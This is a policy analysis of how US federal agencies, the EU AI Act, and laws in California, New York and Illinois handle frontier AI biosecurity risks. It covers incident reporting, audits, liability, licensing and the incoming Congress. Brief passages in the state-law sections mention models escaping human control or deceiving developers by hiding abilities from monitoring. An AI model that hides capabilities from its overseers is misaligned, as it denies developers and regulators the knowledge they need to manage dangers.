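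In early October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027.

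The group asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "biosecurity and dual-use applications". This is the clearest sign so far that the administration is considering scientific dangers alongside hacking. The group is also building an early-warning system for companies to tell the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A worrying laboratory test result does not obviously belong on that list, so officials should add it.

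The group's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, although they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting. Companies will probably still take the warning seriously, because one of the leaders runs an agency that can investigate them and another helps shape military technology spending.

On 3 December, US officials met the companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

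The companies also agreed to announce a plan by the end of the year for monitoring their models. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), quoted the White House saying this would cover "critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity". But the stated purpose was to keep models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. A company that wants its audit to cover misuse in biology will have to write that into the auditor's contract.

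The Justice Department has also set up a task force, announced on 5 November, to coordinate AI investigations and lawsuits and develop guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Even the voluntary accord could eventually have legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, including for companies that did not sign. If someone sued a developer over an attack, for example, a court might ask why it had skipped an audit that its competitors accepted.

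### Speed and secrecy against due process

The best argument for these powers is that officials can use them quickly. If a model is giving dangerous help to a weapons programme, officials can't wait a year for a rule. Publishing their reasons might also show other programmes what to ask a model for. Keeping a threshold classified makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below it.

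People who did nothing wrong lose access and cannot find out why. Companies cannot prepare for a standard they have never seen. Hoefer notes that CAISI already tests models but that no published standard connects its findings to particular restrictions. He says officials could either restrict a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already do with other tools, or restrict any model that has a sensitive capability.

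In biology, if officials restricted every model that could answer difficult virology questions, they would have to restrict all the leading ones, and older open models would still answer. If they waited for proof that a model added something new, they might need a laboratory trial lasting months, during which an attacker could get help that nobody can take back. A reasonable compromise would be to restrict a model when there is evidence of a serious new capability, then keep the restriction only if testing shows that the model adds something important.

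How much evidence officials need should also depend on how much a restriction costs. Suppose that shutting down a model for everyone costs society $50 million a day, that officials need 14 days to investigate, and that there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. An immediate shutdown is worthwhile if a real danger would cause more than this much harm during the investigation:

- 14 × $50 million / 0.05 = $14 billion

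Now suppose that the company can turn off only advanced biology, and only for users it has not vetted, at a cost of $2 million a day:

- 14 × $2 million / 0.05 = $560 million

These figures are invented, and they rest on the assumption that both measures would stop the harm equally well. But they show why a narrow restriction can be justified on much weaker evidence than a full shutdown.

Officials could protect companies and users better without a new law. An emergency order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. The Commerce Department could adopt a similar limit for its letters and require written reasons for any extension. If the reasons were classified, it could show them to a company lawyer with a security clearance. An official who had not signed the original letter could hear the company's appeal. Under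 a 14-day limit, Lutnick would have had to justify extending the Fable 5 restrictions in writing on 26 June or let them expire. That day, he exempted some users of Mythos 5 but did not address Fable 5.

A future administration could ignore a limit the department had imposed on itself. These powers also give officials considerable influence over companies they dislike. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told The Register that letting officials help choose who gets a model first could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, as Tom's Hardware reported. An administration could also be lenient with a company it favours. A published standard would make both abuses easier to detect, though it would not prevent them.

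### What a company should prepare

The most useful preparation is the ability to limit access quickly for particular groups of users. A company should be able to turn off one subject, such as advanced virology, while leaving the rest of the model running, and to restrict a model by country, organisation and account type. Anthropic had to disable its models for everyone because it could not reliably distinguish foreign users from American ones.

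A company should verify organisations in advance and keep a current list of those with a strong need for its model, such as vaccine laboratories and hospitals. This is better than checking every customer's nationality, which would be intrusive, and most customers will never ask about anything sensitive. Lutnick's exemption was a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, so a company with such a list ready could ask for a similar exemption on the first day. It should still collect citizenship and immigration status from the few users who have access to its most dangerous capabilities.

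The company should also plan for foreign staff losing access to its models. Under the June letter, a foreign engineer could not work on the models without a licence, even to repair the safeguard that had caused the problem. The company should know which other employees could keep each model and its safeguards running, and should draft a licence application for the foreign staff in advance.

A company should keep a short file of evidence on each major model, including what the model can do without safeguards, what comparable models can already do, and which safeguards the company could strengthen within a few days. This would help the company argue its case with officials under either approach Hoefer describes. Customer contracts should explain what happens if the government restricts a model, and important customers should have an older model to fall back on.

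Companies should rehearse all of this at least once a year. A team could receive a mock letter in the morning and try to comply by evening without cutting off users the letter doesn't cover. Engineers might discover, for example, that a restricted user can still reach the model through another company's product.

A company should decide in advance how it will handle an informal request like the one OpenAI received. It should ask the official to put the request in writing, with a reason and an end date, and it should tell the board the same day. If the official refuses, the company can still agree to a short delay, but it should record who asked, what they asked for and when it will reconsider.

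## Using laws and public institutions

Laws are harder for companies to ignore than informal requests, and harder to reverse than a president's order, which can be withdrawn overnight. The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. Britain has no such law and relies on public institutions.

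The table compares the four laws. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name CBRN risks? | Yes, mainly in its code of practice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it reach models used only inside a company? | Mostly no | Yes, through regular summaries | Yes, through regular summaries | Yes, through regular summaries |
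| Does it reach small specialised science models? | No | No | No | No |
| Does it require outside testing? | Usually, for companies that signed the code | No | No | No, but it requires yearly audits from 2028 |
| Can anyone stop a release? | Nobody approves models in advance, but the Commission can order restrictions or a recall | No | No | No |
| Computing threshold (operations in training) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
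| Revenue threshold for the full duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Because the Act states these duties only briefly, the European Commission had independent experts write a code of practice that sets out one way to meet them. The code's chapter on safety and security lists CBRN risks as one of four types of risk that every signatory must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta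 refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Under the code, a company decides in advance how much risk is acceptable and proceeds with a model only if the risk stays below that level. By the time the model goes on sale, the company must give the Commission's AI Office a report on the dangers it assessed. It must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or no qualified evaluator can be found. The code is the only one of the four regimes that comes close to requiring outside tests for biological danger, but GovAI found that companies keep a lot of discretion over how they evaluate risk.

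Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, fine the developer, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine would be $600 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in any of the three American states. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these powers yet.

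The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A protein-design tool that a university builds for its own biologists would be exempt. GPT-6 Astra would not, since OpenAI also sells it for office work and programming. GPT-Rosalind-6 is a harder case. Its customers are all scientists, but it has the same parameters as Astra, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that it is a separate model made only for research.

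A second exemption covers AI systems when they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells one model to both hospitals and an army, the Act still covers the hospitals' version. It would not cover a weapons laboratory's private system, however dangerous. The Act also mostly exempts models that a company uses only internally, so it would do little about a developer that kept a powerful biology model only for its own drug research.

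### California, New York and Illinois

The three American laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definitions cover three ways a model could do this: giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and escaping human control.

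A conventional bomb is not a CBRN weapon, so help with an attack like the Oklahoma City bombing would generally fall outside the definition, however many people it killed. The laws also exclude information that is publicly available elsewhere in "substantially similar form". This exclusion is sensible for a single textbook fact, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that gathers scattered facts and corrects a novice's mistakes.

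None of the three laws covers small biological design tools, which are too specialised and need too little computing to qualify. A biology version of a large general model is more likely to qualify, because developers must count the computing used to train the original model as well as any further training. Only a handful of models now exceed the threshold, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

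California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. The developer may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law thus makes a company's voluntary policy enforceable, but the company still writes the policy. If it materially changes a threshold, as Anthropic did when it reworded CB-2, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission.

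New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), has no such prohibition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final law omits outside audits and whistleblower protections. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalties fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

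New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, including new reporting requirements. The office could therefore respond to a new danger without waiting for the legislature. California's law grants no comparable general power.

Illinois went further on audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report. The developer and auditor may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The audit covers whether the company followed the law and its own framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says companies must comply with "their own standards". A company with a weak framework could therefore pass easily, and the auditor would not have to test the model on biology.

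New York and Illinois also prohibit large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mainly lists owners, offices and contacts. Unlike a licensing system, the laws do not let officials reject a developer because its model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

California enacted two AI auditing laws in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, CIO Dive reported. Neither law requires developers to hire an assessor or auditor. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments in August that removed a proposed state commission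 from SB 813 and clarified that an audit is not required to develop or release a model. The laws may still be useful in biology, where there are few evaluators and a company's board may not know which to trust.

### A dangerous finding under each law

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a large American developer finds in internal tests that an unreleased model gives expert-level help towards a biological weapon. Nobody outside the company has used the model, and nobody has been hurt. The company plans to sell it in Europe and the United States. On a plain reading of the laws, it would have these duties:

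- In California, it has nothing to report immediately. The law requires a report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", but that means actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, normally every three months, so the finding should appear in the next one.
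- In New York, the deadline for incidents is 72 hours, but a test result does not start the clock there either. The three-monthly summary goes to the new office in the Department of Financial Services.
- In Illinois, the company would have 72 hours to report an incident to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The finding alone is not an incident, so it again belongs in the three-monthly summary, which goes to the agency.
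- In the EU, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, so it has probably done that already. If it signed the code, it must include the finding in the report it gives the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale.
- In Britain, and under US federal law, it has no specific duty to report the finding. It can tell UK AISI or CAISI voluntarily. The federal review under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary, and its tests concern hacking.

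No government is therefore certain to hear about the finding quickly. If the company sent its last summaries on 31 January, the American states might not hear about it until the end of April, when the model could already be on sale. The company might even argue that the finding did not belong in the summaries, because it had tested the model to prepare for a release and had not assessed any risk from internal use.

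If thieves steal the model's parameters, the American laws count the theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, whereas the EU's code requires signatories to report a serious theft within five days. If the model had hidden its ability from the company's ordinary monitoring, the deception might count as an incident in all three states, although openly showing the same ability would not.

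Employees could report the finding sooner. If staff who work on these risks reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, California and Illinois protect them when they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. A tester could use this channel to raise a concern with the board even if management left it out of a presentation.

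A better rule would require a company to tell one federal office within about 72 hours of confirming such a finding. Reporting to a single office, rather than one in each state, would leave fewer copies of the report to steal. New York could probably require a short notice under its existing powers. But a duty to report alarming results would, on its own, reward companies that tested less, so lawmakers should combine it with minimum testing requirements.

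### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain is putting money into defences against the attacks that these laws are meant to prevent. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab will use frontier AI to strengthen biosecurity, starting with early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments, according to a government description carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Both would also help in a natural outbreak, so the money would not be wasted if AI-assisted attacks turned out to be unlikely. When a company gains a few months by withholding a dangerous model, the lab could use that time to work on these defences.

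The government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with trusted access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind has agreed to work with the lab on research, and Basecamp Research, a British company, will supply models that work with biological data.

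The lab is to be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, but the government has not yet given details of the committee. Most of the lab's promised resources would come from companies that gain if the public believes AI helps biosecurity more than it harms it. Credits would also make the lab more dependent on a donor than cash would, because the lab can spend them only on the donor's products. If its scientists build a disease-detection system around one company's model, they may hesitate to criticise that company or switch to a better model.

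This conflict of interest matters less for a laboratory that develops vaccines than it would for a regulator, because biologists can test whether a vaccine works, whoever paid for the computing. It would become serious if ministers later asked the lab to judge how dangerous its donors' models were, or to advise on whether to restrict them. The government should pay for any such work entirely with public money, and give the donors no role in appointments to the advisory committee. It should also ask each company to guarantee access for several years, whatever the lab publishes. Britain can't take access for granted, because the White House has already asked American companies to hold back models from UK AISI.

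With the institutional approach, Britain avoids writing rules that may soon be out of date and can recruit specialists who can respond to a new danger within weeks. But the lab has no power over a developer that refuses to cooperate, and careless developers are the most likely to refuse.

### Testing, liability and rules for biology

Several proposals would go further than the existing laws. The mildest is mandatory testing, which would require every developer above a threshold to give a government body a safeguard-free version of its model for a fixed period before release. The body would report its findings but could not block the release. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would require developers of the largest models to take part in an evaluation programme at the Energy Department before deployment. The department has an advantage in testing models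 for nuclear risks because the NNSA is part of it.

Mandatory testing would need much more public money than the government now spends. If CAISI had to examine 30 models a year on its $10 million budget, it would have about $330,000 for each, including salaries and computing. That could pay for question sets and some red-teaming, but not for a laboratory trial.

Liability would make developers pay for harm after it happens. A victim of an attack can already sue under ordinary law, but would usually have to show that the developer was careless and that its model made a real difference. The developer would reply that the attacker chose to commit a crime and could have used another model. Neither New York's law nor Illinois's creates a new right for victims to sue, and New York's expressly lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible. Legislators could make developers strictly liable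 for certain attacks. Victims would then not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to show that the model contributed to the harm.

Strict liability works poorly when a company could cause far more harm than it could pay for. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that causes $100 billion in damage:

- Expected harm to the public: $100 billion / 10,000 = $10 million a year
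- Expected loss to the company: $50 million / 10,000 = $5,000 a year

The start-up would have little financial reason to spend even $10,000 a year on preventing the attack. Compulsory insurance could help. If the start-up had to carry $5 billion of cover, an insurer would charge at least $500,000 a year and might offer a discount for better safeguards. The United States has had a similar requirement for nuclear power stations since 1957. Each operator buys private insurance of about $500 million per site, and the whole industry shares the cost of a larger accident up to a total of roughly $16 billion. In return, the law caps what the companies can owe.

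Insurers would find AI risks much harder to price. They have no past AI-assisted epidemics to learn from, and one attack could lead to claims against several developers. An insurer that had to guess might refuse cover, and the insurance requirement would then effectively ban small developers.

Biological data and design tools need their own rules because existing laws don't cover them. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) makes separate recommendations for general-purpose models, biological data and biological AI tools. This division makes sense because each has different owners. A law could leave nearly all biological data open and require vetting for the small part that would most help someone make a virus more dangerous. The agencies that fund the research could apply the rule first, because they already set conditions on how scientists share results.

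A law could cover any design tool, whatever its size, that was trained on restricted data or can design certain dangerous agents. The developer would have to get an expert assessment before publishing the tool. Many of these developers are university groups that give their work away, and a full safety review might cost more than the project. A public body should therefore do the assessments free of charge and set itself a short deadline. The law could not stop a group abroad from publishing a similar tool.

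### Whether to license dangerous models

Under a licensing law, a developer could not release a covered model until an official approved it. In April 2024 four US senators, including the Republican Mitt Romney and the Democrat Jack Reed, proposed licensing frontier models, with reviews limited to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks.

The argument for licensing is that some mistakes, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, cannot be corrected afterwards. Fines and lawsuits come too late, and the damage could exceed the value of the company that caused it. Governments already require approval before a company sells a new drug or starts a nuclear reactor, even though most applicants are competent and honest. A licence would also relieve the pressure that led Anthropic to drop its unconditional pledge, because a careful company would lose much less by waiting if its rivals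 had to wait too. Officials can also use classified intelligence that the developer's safety team does not have.

The argument against licensing is that nobody can yet tell a safe model from a dangerous one well enough. A drug regulator can ask for a trial that measures a drug's effect on patients, but an AI regulator cannot run a trial of a biological attack, and even Active Site's harmless substitute left the answer uncertain. Officials might approve any model submitted with enough paperwork, or block any model they did not understand. Large companies could withstand the delay more easily than small ones. An administration that disliked a company could hold up its products without admitting why, and foreign open-weight models would remain available to anyone willing to ignore the law.

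Some invented numbers show how much depends on the tests. Suppose that 30 models apply in a year, two of them are really too dangerous to release, and the regulator stops 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones:

- Dangerous models stopped: 2 × 0.8 = 1.6
- Safe models stopped: 28 × 0.1 = 2.8

Nearly two-thirds of the models it stopped would be safe, and about one dangerous model would still get through every two and a half years. That might be acceptable if stopping a model meant only that the public version could not answer advanced virology questions. The loss would be very large if stopping it also kept the model from programmers, teachers and hospitals.

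Requiring a licence for every frontier model looks premature. A narrower licence is easier to justify. A company would need one before offering the public a specified capability, such as advanced help with dangerous viruses, or releasing the weights of a model that had it. The regulator should have to decide within perhaps 60 days and give written reasons that a court could review. Congress should require testing before it requires licences, because a few years of results would show whether officials can make these decisions well. If tests found a model that clearly helped people build weapons, there would no longer be a good case for waiting.

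### The Congress elected in November 2026

The Congress that meets in January 2027 will be more willing to regulate AI than the current one. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the non-profit 80,000 Hours and wants the government to slow AI development. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so a bill that every Democrat supported would also need the votes of four Republican senators. If President Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, including those of 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives.

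Wiblin thinks a strong standalone law is unlikely for now, but that some narrower measures could win large majorities in both parties. One would make companies protect their models' parameters from foreign theft. That would matter a lot for biology, because a thief doesn't have to pass a company's vetting. He is less sure about protections for whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports to Congress.

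Congress could also attach a measure to a bill that the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin suggests using such a bill to properly fund the body formerly called CAISI, which would be a sensible first step towards mandatory testing. Committees could also hold hearings, which need no presidential signature. They could ask companies under oath whether they have found dangerous capabilities in biology that they did not publish, and hear the details in a closed session. Bills that the current Congress does not pass will expire in January, so supporters of mandatory DNA screening may have to start again.

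Federal law could also override the state laws, and California's statute expressly gives way where it does. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress does not appear to have overridden the frontier laws yet, and the election has made it less likely to do so without passing a federal replacement.

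A more plausible outcome is a trade in which companies get one set of rules instead of several and supporters of regulation get national requirements. That could be a good bargain, since California, New York and Illinois are poorly placed to judge classified weapons risks and their laws largely repeat one another. But if the federal law required only published frameworks and incident reports, the country would lose Illinois's audits and New York's power to write new rules, and officials could still be the last to learn of the finding in the worked case. All three state laws let a federal incident-reporting standard replace their own if it is at least equivalent, though Illinois accepts one only if the federal rules also require outside audits. Congress could apply the same principle by leaving each state duty in force until an equivalent federal one is working.

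Wiblin expects that only another shocking incident would win enough votes to overcome a veto. After such an event, many legislators who knew little about AI would be writing rules for it, and the public might want to punish the industry. If the incident involved a pathogen, a hurried law could easily ban useful work on vaccines while missing the small design tools. Biologists and congressional staff should draft a narrow bill now, while they have time to ask vaccine laboratories what work the bill would prevent.
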